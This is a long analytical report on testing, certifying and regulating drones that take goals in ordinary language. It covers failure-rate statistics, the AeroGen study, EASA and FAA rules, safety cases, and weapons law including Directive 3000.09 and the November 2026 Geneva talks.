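(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The true failure rate could still be higher than the bound, but a system with a rate that high would get through the tests without a failure less than one time in 20.

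| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

(The table uses the exact formula. The shortcut gives slightly too high a figure when there are few trials, such as 15% for 20 trials.) At 20 flights a day, 30,000 flights would take more than four years.

One failure in n flights raises the bound from about 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n. A team that wants to claim a failure rate below 1% and has one failure in its first 300 flights needs about 470 flights in total, with no more failures. If the team repairs the fault, it can't delete the failure and keep the other 299 flights, because those flights tested a different system.

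The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use. Suppose a team flies 300 times over ten days, 30 flights a day. If the weather and light hardly change within a day, the later flights of each day add little. A common correction is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (flights per day − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the results from one day are, from 0 (no more than those from different days) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the 300 flights are worth about 19 independent ones, and the bound is about 14% instead of 1%. No correction helps with conditions that never came up. A thousand clean flights in summer tell us very little about snow.

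### AeroGen's 25 successes

In *AeroGen*, Astu and Simmhan (2026) describe a system in which a language model writes a complete program for each mission. They tested it on five kinds of mission: delivering to three places, surveying a farm, following a power cable, inspecting radio towers, and finding and tracking a person in a hazard vest. Every program written by either of two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the first attempt.

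That 100% success rate comes from 25 runs, five for each mission. By the formula above, the failure rate could be as high as 11% overall and 45% for any one mission. Astu and Simmhan use a slightly different method, the Wilson interval, which puts the success rate between 87% and 100% overall and between 57% and 100% for a single mission. They state that these figures aren't reliability guarantees. An operator who inspects only radio towers should use the single-mission range, because only five of the runs are relevant.

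AeroGen also completed 20 simpler navigation tasks five times each. Those 100 runs without a failure lower the upper bound on its failure rate to 3%, but the tasks involved no cameras or searching.

Each set of five runs apparently used the same request, written by the researchers. The runs therefore show how much the model's programs vary between attempts, but not what happens when someone else words the request differently.

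In the delivery and survey missions, a run succeeded if the drone stayed within 0.2 metres of the expected path and obeyed the altitude and boundary limits. In the other missions, the drone had to meet a list of conditions, such as covering the search area, switching to tracking after detecting a person, and stopping before the battery ran out. These checks are careful, but they don't require the person in the vest to be the one the user wanted, so a run could succeed even if the drone tracked a passing road worker.

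The cable and tower missions ran only in simulation. Outdoors, Astu and Simmhan flew a DJI Ryze Tello, a very small quadcopter, no higher than 2 metres, and the person search covered an area of 8 by 4 metres. That was a sensible start, but a heavier drone flying at 20 m/s would need separate tests. Astu and Simmhan don't claim that AeroGen can handle moving obstacles, failing sensors or outdated maps, and they advise keeping a geofence, an emergency stop and run-time monitors.

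### Getting by with fewer flights

Few developers can afford 30,000 flights of every version, so they use other kinds of evidence, each of which depends on its own assumptions.

Simulation makes trials cheap, but it can't replace real flights one for one:

real failure rate ≤ rate of failures the simulator shows + rate of failures it misses

A drone's failure rate in real flight is at most its failure rate in simulation plus the rate at which missions succeed in simulation but fail in reality. Running 30,000 simulations without a failure can limit the first rate to about 0.01%, but only real flights can limit the second. If a team repeats 300 of the simulated missions with a real drone and all succeed, the second rate could still be 1%, and so could the total. Simulation alone therefore can't support a claim of one failure in 10,000, however many missions the team simulates.

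Simulation is a much better way to study rare conditions than waiting for them in real flights. Suppose strong gusts affect 1% of flights. If 300 simulated flights in strong gusts produce no failures, and this puts an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate in those conditions, then gusts add at most 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A team that waited for gusts would need about 30,000 real flights to encounter 300 of them. These figures hold if the simulator reproduces gusts accurately and gusts do affect 1% of flights.

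A formal proof shows mathematically that software obeys a rule for every possible input, while tests cover only a sample. DroneServer blocked all 62 out-of-bounds commands, but its true failure rate could still be nearly 5%. The geofence check only compares numbers, so an engineer could probably prove that it rejects every point outside the fence, and would then need no statistics for that rule. This kind of proof can't show whether the drone has picked the right person, and it would assume that the map, the units and the drone's estimate of its position are correct. Engineers still have to test such assumptions in flight, because at least two of the assumptions behind SANDO's proof failed on the real drone.

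Developers can also test the planner and its safeguards separately:

rate of harm = rate of dangerous commands × share of them that the safeguards miss

Suppose the planner issues no dangerous commands in 300 test flights, which limits the rate to about 1% of flights. Suppose the safeguards also stop all 3,000 dangerous commands that testers plant on a bench, which limits their failure rate to about 0.1%. Multiplying these limits implies that a dangerous command would get past the safeguards in at most about one flight in 100,000. Showing this with flights alone would take about 300,000 flights. The calculation assumes that the planted commands resemble those the planner would produce, and that whatever makes the planner fail doesn't also disable the safeguards. An error in the drone's satellite positioning could do both.

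The simplest way to reduce the testing burden is to allow fewer kinds of mission. The system might accept only requests that fit a form, such as "find one person in a [colour] top within [distance] of the marked [object]". With eight colours, four distances and five kinds of object, there are only 160 possible requests, and a team could simulate each one a hundred times. Users could still speak freely if a language model filled in the form and they approved it. The form gives up some of the flexibility that makes language useful, and it works only if the drone can tell when the weather or light is outside the tested range.

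### When the model or the prompt changes

A team that replaces the language model or edits its standing instructions has a new planner. Astu and Simmhan measured how much such changes affect the success rate on the same five missions, and the table gives their results.

| Language model | Information in the prompt | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 | Complete | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Complete | 92% |
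| o3-mini | Complete | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | Without the drone's speed, battery and sensors | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | Without obstacles, flight corridors and local rules | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | Without the available computers and recognition software | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | Without any of these three | 8% |

Each figure is based on only 25 runs, so the difference between 92% and 100% could easily be due to chance, but the larger differences are clearly real. When Astu and Simmhan removed only the example programs from the prompt, all five missions failed. Someone shortening the prompt to save money might well consider that change minor.

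They also point out that retrying a cheap model is affordable. One that succeeds 20% of the time needs five attempts on average, which cost about 20 cents in total. But retrying until a program passes simulation is risky, because it gives faulty programs more chances to pass. If the simulator passes 5% of faulty programs, then out of every 100 programs from this model, 20 good ones and 4 faulty ones pass, so one approved program in six is faulty. For a model that succeeds 92% of the time, about one approved program in 230 would be faulty.

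Results from the old model don't carry over to the new one. If the old model completed 300 clean trials and the new one has completed 30, the bound on the new one's failure rate is about 10%. Evidence that doesn't depend on the planner, such as braking tests or a proof about the geofence checker, still applies. The team should also run both models on the same requests and read every case where they differ, because a model that is better on average may still fail at something the old one handled.

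A supplier can update a model it provides over the internet at any time, and the company using the model may not know. The contract should require the supplier to keep the same version, and the drone should record which version produced each plan.

### Guidance on learned components in aviation

DO-178 doesn't suit a neural network, because the network learns to recognise a red jacket from training data, and no line of code corresponds to that behaviour. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is therefore writing separate rules. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are jointly writing a technical standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

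*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper about a chip design for neural networks, explains how the joint standard is meant to work. Development follows a W shape, or two Vs side by side. In the first V, engineers design and validate the model. In the second, they put it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again there, because developers often simplify a model to fit a small computer, which can change its outputs. Regulators are expected to accept the standard as a way to comply with EASA's future rules.

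In a conference paper, EASA (2026) says it wants such assurance to provide evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operating conditions. The evidence must include how developers chose and labelled the data. The agency warns that AI systems can be sensitive to model updates, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough.

EASA sorts AI by its relationship to the user. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no real-time human intervention. (NELV's scale has different levels, which describe a language model's share of the planning.) A language-tasked drone would be at Level 2 under close human oversight and at Level 3 otherwise.

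Most of the guidance was still unfinished in autumn 2026.

| Document | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07 | General standards for Levels 1 and 2 | Published in November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses still pending on 10 September |
| EASA's second proposal | Rules for particular areas of aviation | Still to come on 10 September |
| EASA's concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
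| ED-324/ARP6983 | Developing and assuring equipment that uses machine learning | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
| Supporting reports for ED-324, including one on reinforcement learning | Use cases and gaps in the standard | Drafts, due in June 2027 |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports the status of the two proposals, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gives the status of the standard and its supporting reports. The date for ED-324 has already slipped from June 2026, the target given in August 2025 slides from the joint committee, SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 (2025).

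It isn't yet clear how well this guidance will fit a language model. A company that trained its own detector can explain how it chose and labelled the pictures, but a drone maker that uses another company's language model may know little about the training data. EASA lists large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at its conference in Cologne in September 2026. When it announced the concept paper, EASA (2026) acknowledged that Level 3 allows for operations where the human user may not be present. The paper is guidance for discussion, so a developer can't get a drone approved just by following it.

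### The Pentagon's rule on code written by AI

The US Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, classes AI-written code as "unverified input". Developers remain fully accountable for this code and must review and test it about as rigorously as human-written code. A human must approve any AI-written change to a safety-critical function.

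This requirement plainly covers a programmer who uses AI to help write an autopilot. It less clearly covers AeroGen's method, in which a model writes a new program for every mission. The instruction defines software broadly, as instructions that cause a computer to perform an operation, and requires review of all AI-generated code, including scripts, so a program for one flight seems to qualify. But the requirement appears under software development, and the detailed review must happen before the code is "integrated into a codebase", which may never happen to a program that runs once. The rule probably applies to such a program without specifying when the review should happen, or who could do it if the drone writes new code in flight.

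Other designs are harder to classify. The model in PEACE produces a list such as takeoff(5), forward(3), which a developer could describe as data rather than code. A vision-language-action model produces movements, so a reviewer has nothing to read.

Another part of the instruction requires the military to set measurable benchmarks for each "AI-enabled capability", check before deployment that the system meets them, and keep monitoring it in use. This applies to a planner whether or not its output counts as code. Teams must also record the models and versions they use to generate or test software. The instruction exempts research and prototypes in four funding categories until they move into acquisition or operational use, so it does not yet cover some experimental drones.

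Under an EASA principle for software tools, a tool may not need its own approval if somebody fully and independently checks everything it produces. Otherwise, if people rely on its output, the tool has to meet a standard that matches the risk. EASA wrote this about tools that approved organisations use, but the same reasoning would work for software that generates a drone's programs. Before take-off, a person could review a program with the help of a constraint checker, although AeroGen's longest program had 407 lines and a hurried reviewer might just approve it. In flight nobody has time to review a program, so the developer would have to test the generator itself as a safety-critical part.

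### A safety case for one kind of search

A safety case should cover one type of mission, because evidence from searches is of little use in judging deliveries. Suppose a rescue team wants a drone to search around a rural car park for a missing person, using a description of their jacket. The drone may photograph a possible match and report the position, but it may not descend below 20 metres, follow anyone or drop anything. These limits make the safety case much easier to argue, because a wrong match wastes time but doesn't bring the drone down towards a stranger.

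EASA's paper suggests questions for regulators to ask about AI systems, and most of them make good headings.

| Heading | What the case would contain |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding and photographing one person; a list of excluded uses, such as crowds and night flights |
| Operating conditions | Daylight, wind up to 8 m/s, a search area of up to one square kilometre, and the tested colours and forms of request |
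| Hazards | The drone falls on somebody, hits a mast or leaves the area; it reports the wrong person or misses the right one |
| Evidence | For each hazard, the number of trials, their conditions and every failure |
| Human role | Who approves the plan, who confirms a match, how long they have, and how often they catch planted errors |
| Monitoring in use | How the team records near misses and detects a decline in performance |
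| Access for the regulator | Flight logs, test data and the versions of every model and prompt |

The team needs a separate safety argument for each hazard. For falls, the team might use 3,000 flights without a fall to show that the drone falls on fewer than one flight in 1,000. Flights by the same aircraft on other work could count, because the language model has little effect on whether a motor fails. If people occupy at most 1% of the ground under the route, the chance that a falling drone hits somebody is below one in 100,000 per flight.

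When the drone detects a person, it stops to take photographs, and if it hovers directly overhead, the 1% in that argument no longer applies. A reviewer should catch this flaw, and the team could fix it by making the drone photograph people from 20 or 30 metres to one side, then testing that the constraint checker enforces the distance.

The safety argument must also cover the risk that the drone misses the person it is looking for. The operator's screen should show the remaining chance that somebody is in an area the drone has already searched.

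Finally, the safety case has to state what would suspend it. A new camera, language model or prompt would suspend it until the team had repeated the affected tests. A single flight outside the search area, or a request to use the drone in a town, would also suspend it.

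## The rules that apply to flights and to weapons

A rescue team with a finished safety case still needs permission to fly. Civil aviation rules protect people on the ground and in other aircraft, so they deal mostly with where a drone flies, how it might fail and who is responsible for it. An armed drone is also subject to the law of armed conflict, which governs whom and what it may attack. Approval under one set of rules does not count as approval under the other.

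### Permission to fly in the United States

Most small civil drones in the United States fly under Part 107 of the FAA's regulations, which covers aircraft under 55 pounds (25 kilograms). A certificated remote pilot is responsible for each flight and must normally keep the drone in sight. Part 107 doesn't ban software that chooses the drone's route, but the pilot must be able to redirect the aircraft.

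The line-of-sight rule makes it hard to search a wood. According to AIN's *NBAA* (2025), pilots need a waiver or exemption for each flight beyond line of sight, although in practice one waiver can cover many similar flights. DroneXL (2025) lists other routes to permission, including a separate certificate for public safety agencies and, for delivery companies, a part of the rules written for air carriers.

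The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the FAA amended Part 107 in 2021 to allow some flights over people. The limits depend on how badly the drone could hurt somebody. In one category, the drone may cause no more injury than a rigid object that delivers 11 foot-pounds (about 15 joules) of energy. A rigid one-kilogram object reaches that energy after falling 1.5 metres, so a search drone of ordinary size would probably have to carry a parachute or stay to one side of the people it photographs.

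### The proposed Part 108

The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule, published on 7 August 2025, would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight without waivers, but it was still not in force on 3 December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the final text since 10 July, and that the FAA's legal deadline was 7 December. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, Pete Meachum, a senior transport official, says the final rule will closely match the proposal, so the proposal is a reasonable guide to what is coming.

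Part 108 would make a company, rather than a pilot, responsible for the flight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (beyond visual line of sight), an operations supervisor would answer for overall safety, and a flight coordinator would watch the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The company would need approval for the area where it intends to fly, and would have to plan for losing communication with a drone. Flights would stay at or below 400 feet (about 120 metres). Simpler operations would need only a permit, while those with heavier drones or larger fleets would need a certificate and closer oversight.

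The proposal has five categories of population density, with stricter limits where more people live. It excludes flights over large open-air gatherings such as concerts and crowded parks.

It also limits what the flight coordinator can do. According to a passage DroneXL quotes from the FAA's explanation, the coordinator can't use a joystick and can give only simple commands, such as a change of speed, altitude or heading. If the manufacturer's instructions didn't call for a coordinator, and the FAA accepted this, the drone could fly with nobody watching it.

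DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) summarises the objections in more than 3,000 public comments. Many operators argued that the proposed ban on manual control makes flights less safe because a human can no longer step in. A skilled pilot can indeed sometimes rescue a drone from a situation its designers didn't foresee, but someone supervising several distant drones over delayed video may well crash one by taking the controls. For a drone that takes its goals in ordinary language, a well-tested command to stop and hold is probably more useful than manual control, provided that somebody is there to give it.

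Pilots' groups also objected to the proposed right-of-way rules. Drones would have to give way to aircraft that broadcast their position by radio, but in many places aircraft without that equipment would have to give way to drones. Because the proposal also bars drones from using the same broadcast system, a crop-duster's pilot might get no electronic warning of a drone they must avoid. If the drone can change its route in flight, the pilot can't learn its path beforehand either. The FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026, and AVweb reports that government auditors later found gaps in the FAA's planning for it.

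### Europe's three categories

The European Union sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. An operator needs no prior permission in the "open" category. In the "specific" category, the operator usually needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority, though a declaration is enough for some standard kinds of flight. The "certified" category covers flights such as carrying passengers, and its rules resemble those for crewed aircraft.

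*UAS Operations in the 'Open' and 'Specific' Categories*, an annex to the EU regulation on unmanned aircraft systems (UAS), contains the detailed limits. A drone in the open category must weigh less than 25 kilograms, remain in sight, normally stay within 120 metres of the ground and keep away from crowds.

How far a drone must stay from other people depends on whether they are "uninvolved", which EASA defines as not taking part in the operation or not knowing the operator's instructions and safety precautions. A search team that met this rule easily in a test, where a volunteer posing in a red jacket can count as involved, may have trouble meeting it in the real search, because a missing person who has never heard of the drone is uninvolved.

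The open category also excludes autonomous drones. EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020) describes an automatic drone as one that flies routes its operator set before take-off, with a pilot ready to take over if something unforeseen happens. An autonomous drone flies safely without a pilot's intervention, using AI to handle emergencies. Automatic drones may fly in all three categories, but autonomous ones may fly only in the specific or certified category, where the checks are closer.

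A language-tasked drone under human supervision fits neither description. It doesn't follow a route fixed beforehand, but it may still need a pilot when something goes wrong. The EU regulation defines an autonomous operation more narrowly, as one in which the pilot *cannot* intervene. By that test, a drone that rewrites its plan every minute isn't autonomous as long as the pilot can stop it. An operator could cite this definition to argue for the open category, but asking the authority first would be safer, because EASA evidently considered the drone's abilities as well as the pilot's.

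In the specific category, the organisation that holds the authorisation must name a competent remote pilot for each flight. If the operation is autonomous, the organisation must instead make sure that somebody holds each of the pilot's responsibilities.

The three categories remain the basis of European drone law, but EASA's answer about autonomy dates from October 2020, and the agency has not finished its guidance on assuring AI. In the "specific" category, an authority can already approve a drone that takes its goals in ordinary language, but it has no settled standard for judging the language model.

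### The SORA risk assessment

Operators usually apply to fly in the specific category with a specific operations risk assessment, or SORA, a method developed by an international group of aviation authorities. The operator first scores the danger to people on the ground, using the drone's size and speed and the population density. In version 2.5, a drone up to one metre across and no faster than 25 m/s scores 3 over an area with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, and 5 over an area with between 500 and 5,000. Measures such as a parachute can lower the score.

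A second score measures the chance of meeting other aircraft. Together, the two scores give a level from I to VI, which determines how much evidence the operator needs. In uncontrolled airspace at low altitude, the example drone would typically be at level II in the countryside and level IV over a town.

Level II corresponds to roughly one loss of control in 100 flight hours, and level IV to one in 10,000. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule for trials without a failure, an operator who relied only on flight records would need about 300 hours without a loss of control for level II and 30,000 for level IV. Under SORA, operators can also use design checks, training and procedures as evidence. EASA has proposed standard ways to meet SORA's requirements, which are called operational safety objectives.

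SORA gives credit for protective measures that the proposed Part 108 may ignore. Drone companies commenting on the proposal complained that the FAA measured risk almost entirely by population density, even at a fenced mine or building site. SORA treats an area as controlled if the operator can keep uninvolved people out, and the example drone would score only 1 in such an area.

### When the plan changes in flight

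SORA assesses a volume of airspace, with a margin for things going wrong and a buffer on the ground around it. The score depends on the most densely populated part, so the operator can't average a village with the fields around it. Assessing a volume suits a drone that changes its own plan, because the authority doesn't need to know the exact route if every place the drone could reach is inside the volume and the geofence works.

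Under a simple rule, the ground buffer is at least as wide as the drone's flying height. In the earlier example, that would barely contain the drone that cut its motors at 100 metres, and it would not contain the one that drifted under a parachute.

| Rules | Who is responsible | Flight beyond sight | Changing the plan in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 107 | Remote pilot | Needs a waiver | Allowed if the pilot can redirect the drone |
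| Proposed US Part 108 | Operating company, through its supervisor | Routine within an approved area | Expected, though the new route must stay in the area and clear of traffic |
| EU open category | Operator and remote pilot | Not allowed | Unclear for language-tasked drones; EASA bars autonomous ones |
| EU specific category | Operator and, usually, a remote pilot | Allowed with authorisation | Allowed if the risk assessment covers it |

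Part 108 would create another difficulty for a drone that changes its route. Operators would compare planned flights through data services to keep drones apart, and software would check that each drone keeps to its plan. A drone that changed its route without sharing the new one could fly into airspace that another operator believed was empty. The operator would also have to check airspace notices along the intended route. If the drone chose a new route in flight, the software would have to repeat that check, because the one made before take-off wouldn't cover the new route.

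### Military ranges and rescue services

Military ranges come under a different system. In the United States, the FAA sets aside restricted areas around many of them, and other aircraft need permission to enter while an area is active. The armed forces judge whether their own aircraft are fit to fly, and range safety staff set limits for each test. A company may therefore fly a drone legally on a military range without meeting the rules for civil airspace.

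The EU's common aviation rules exclude military flights too. They also exclude police, firefighting and search-and-rescue flights that a public authority carries out or commissions, unless a country chooses to include them. So a state rescue service looking for a missing person may fall under national rules instead of the three categories, while a company demonstrating the same drone to customers would fall under the categories.

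Testing on a closed range doesn't settle whether a weapon would be lawful in a place with civilians in it.

### Telling civilians from combatants

The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The United States hasn't joined it but accepts that the basic duty to distinguish civilians from combatants binds everyone.

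Under the Protocol, attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. They must call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military, and they may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

The treaty does not specify how high a detector's confidence score must be to remove enough doubt. A commander who relied on the 89% in the earlier example, without knowing how rare such vehicles were in the area, would have a poor basis for verification.

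The duty to take precautions applies to the people who plan an attack or decide on it. If they launch a drone that will choose a vehicle to attack several minutes later, they have to judge in advance what the drone may find. That judgement is easier if the drone searches a small area for a short time and can attack only a narrow kind of object. People launching a radar-seeking weapon over an empty sea would know much more about what it might hit than people sending a drone to look for "suspicious vehicles" in a city, though both weapons could count as autonomous.

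### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States carries out similar reviews under its own policy. Each country reviews its own weapons and few publish the results, so outsiders can rarely check how thorough a review was.

A weapon that takes goals in ordinary language is hard to review because its user can invent a new category of target after the review. Lawyers can examine test results for armoured vehicles in open country, but not for every phrase a soldier might use. They could instead approve a fixed list of categories and places, like the restricted request form for searches.

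Updates raise a similar problem, because a retrained detector is no longer the one the lawyers examined. Article 36 doesn't specify how large a change makes a weapon "new".

### US Directive 3000.09

The main U.S. policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 edition. FAS quotes the original definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

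Under the American definition, the Harpy is an autonomous weapon, and so is the drone in the Karlskoga test, even though a standby pilot could have stopped it. A much narrower British definition from 2017 required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which would exclude the Harpy. Governments that agree about what each weapon does can therefore still disagree about whether autonomous weapons already exist.

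Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the US military has some weapons that can act autonomously but fields them as semi-autonomous purely as a matter of policy. A commander could change how soldiers use such a weapon without changing any hardware.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the people who authorise or operate the weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

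Developers have to test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it, and repeat tests after changes. They must show that it completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended and that, if it can't, it stops or prompts the operator for further instructions. They also have to guard against failures such as operator error, degraded communications, coding errors and cyberattacks.

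The 2012 edition also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from starting to select its own targets when it lost contact with its operator. This rule matches the principle that losing the radio link should never give a drone more freedom.

Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before the military fields them. The reviewers include the Pentagon's head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised defences that protect bases and crewed vehicles from sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the need is urgent.

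The 2023 edition added a flowchart to help officials make these decisions, and DefenseScoop (2023) reports that the Pentagon also created a working group to support the senior reviewers. Breaking Defense found no major new limits in the new edition, and an official told the publication that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons rather than banning them.

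### Has the directive changed in 2026?

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the Pentagon must then review it every year. By early December, there was no clear public confirmation that the Pentagon had issued the new version, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the policy, though it may be outdated.

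The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that the revision could endanger American and allied forces if it shortened testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgement. The memorandum doesn't prove that either will happen. Annual reviews could improve the policy because the technology is changing quickly, but a tight deadline gives officials little time to find out which tests have been preventing accidents.

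The Pentagon has also been trying to remove limits set by its suppliers. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth ordered a policy in January requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Pentagon later took what the association calls coercive actions against Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. If suppliers can't set their own limits, the wording of the law and the directive matters more.

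The pressure to move quickly will probably continue. The Pentagon wants a new command for uncrewed forces to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### The unpublished targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on choosing targets. It didn't publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carries Bloomberg's report. The doctrine describes a future move from current systems, in which "a human initiates actions", to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

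The Pentagon replied that it "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". It also said that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

The reply and the doctrine can both be accurate, because the reply describes present practice and the disputed passages describe the future. Whether both are accurate also depends on which decisions count as "critical" and what counts as AI. Patriot fired without a final human command in 2003, but the Pentagon may not count the software it used then as "AI technologies".

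The document also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and tells the military to avoid over-reliance on AI without human oversight. It holds commanders responsible for following the law of war, whatever tools they use. The doctrine shows what planners expect, but it doesn't show that the United States has fielded the kind of weapon it envisions, and it doesn't exempt such a weapon from review under Directive 3000.09.

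### The Geneva agreement of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. A review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 gave government experts a mandate to develop an international instrument within two years. A News reports that the experts will also recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The governments haven't agreed to negotiate a treaty on these weapons.

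Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Khaama Press, which draws on Reuters, reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots described the result as weakened.

About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four others had formally proposed negotiations, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach, and the convention works by consensus. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly resolution calling for an instrument, but even a large majority there can't overrule an objection in Geneva.

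The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict all others. It argues that human control over the use of force needs binding protection. Stop Killer Robots also calls for new international law to ensure such control in *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*. Supporters of a treaty argue that general duties to protect civilians were written for human decision-makers and don't specify how much of a decision a person may leave to a machine. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

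In earlier rounds of the talks, the United States and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient because it already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. American officials added that autonomous functions could make attacks more precise and reduce harm to civilians, and they preferred voluntary commitments. Opponents of a treaty can also point to the disagreement over definitions and the difficulty of checking compliance when two drones may differ only in their software.

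Existing law covers a great deal and already makes deliberate attacks on civilians illegal, but governments have added specific bans to general duties before. In 1995, members of the same convention agreed to prohibit lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before armies had used them widely. The possible gain in precision is a reason to allow some autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show that a rule against unpredictable ones would do harm. The objection about checking compliance is harder to answer, because an inspector can count missiles but can't tell from the outside whether a drone waits for approval.

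If consensus fails again, supporters could write a treaty elsewhere. Campaigners and governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty.

### Whether a sentence can select a target

Neither existing law nor the Geneva mandate settles how far a goal stated in ordinary language counts as a human decision about a particular target. The answer probably depends on how much the goal leaves the software to decide.

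| Instruction to an armed drone | What the person decides | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| A person marks one vehicle on live video | That this vehicle is the target | Where the vehicle has moved |
| "The truck parked north of the bridge" | A description that fitted one truck at the time | Whether the truck there now is the same one |
| "Any armoured vehicle in this area before noon" | A category, a place and a time limit | Which vehicle, and whether it is armoured |
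| "Stop anything that threatens the convoy" | The result they want | What counts as a threat, and what to attack |

Under the American definitions, a weapon following the first instruction would be semi-autonomous, and one following either of the last two would be autonomous. The second instruction is hard to classify. The speaker had one truck in mind, but if it drives away and an aid truck parks in its place, the description fits the aid truck, and the software decides whether to attack it. A developer could still call the weapon semi-autonomous, and so avoid senior review, because an operator "selected" the target in words. The sample order in the Orchestrator challenge, about a threat crossing "Line Bravo", leaves even more for the software to decide.

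No agreed time limit exists for a spoken decision either, and no general rule requires the operator to confirm the software's interpretation. An investigator would need to know what the person said, how the software interpreted it and what the drone could see when it acted, but Article 36 doesn't require a weapon to record this.

Civil rules have a smaller version of the same gap. Under the FAA's proposal, an operator would have to report lost communications, unplanned landings, malfunctions that lead a drone into an unauthorised area, and damage of more than $500. If a drone followed the wrong person in a red jacket for ten minutes and then flew home safely, nothing on that list would require the operator to report it.

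## Public demonstrations and what they should require

A company that has permission to fly doesn't have to tell anyone how often its drone fails, so outsiders usually have to judge the drone from a demonstration. What they can learn depends on who chose the task, who watched, and whether anyone recorded the failed attempts.

### Four kinds of demonstration

| Kind | Who decides what outsiders see | What it can show | Who is at risk |
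|---|---|---|---|
| Released video | The company, after the flight | The system worked at least once | The test crew |
| Invited showing on a closed range | The company picks the task and the day, but guests see the result | The system worked that day on a task the company chose | The crew and the guests |
| Judged competition | Judges, who set the task and record the result | How the system handles a task that outsiders set, including misses and false alarms | The crew, the judges and any helpers on the course |
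| Flight near spectators | The organiser | How the staff and the drone cope with a crowd nearby | Members of the public |

A released video is the weakest evidence, because the company can keep filming until the mission succeeds. If a drone completes its mission on 30% of attempts, the company has a 97% chance of filming at least one success in ten attempts. That video could look just like one of a drone that succeeds 95% of the time.

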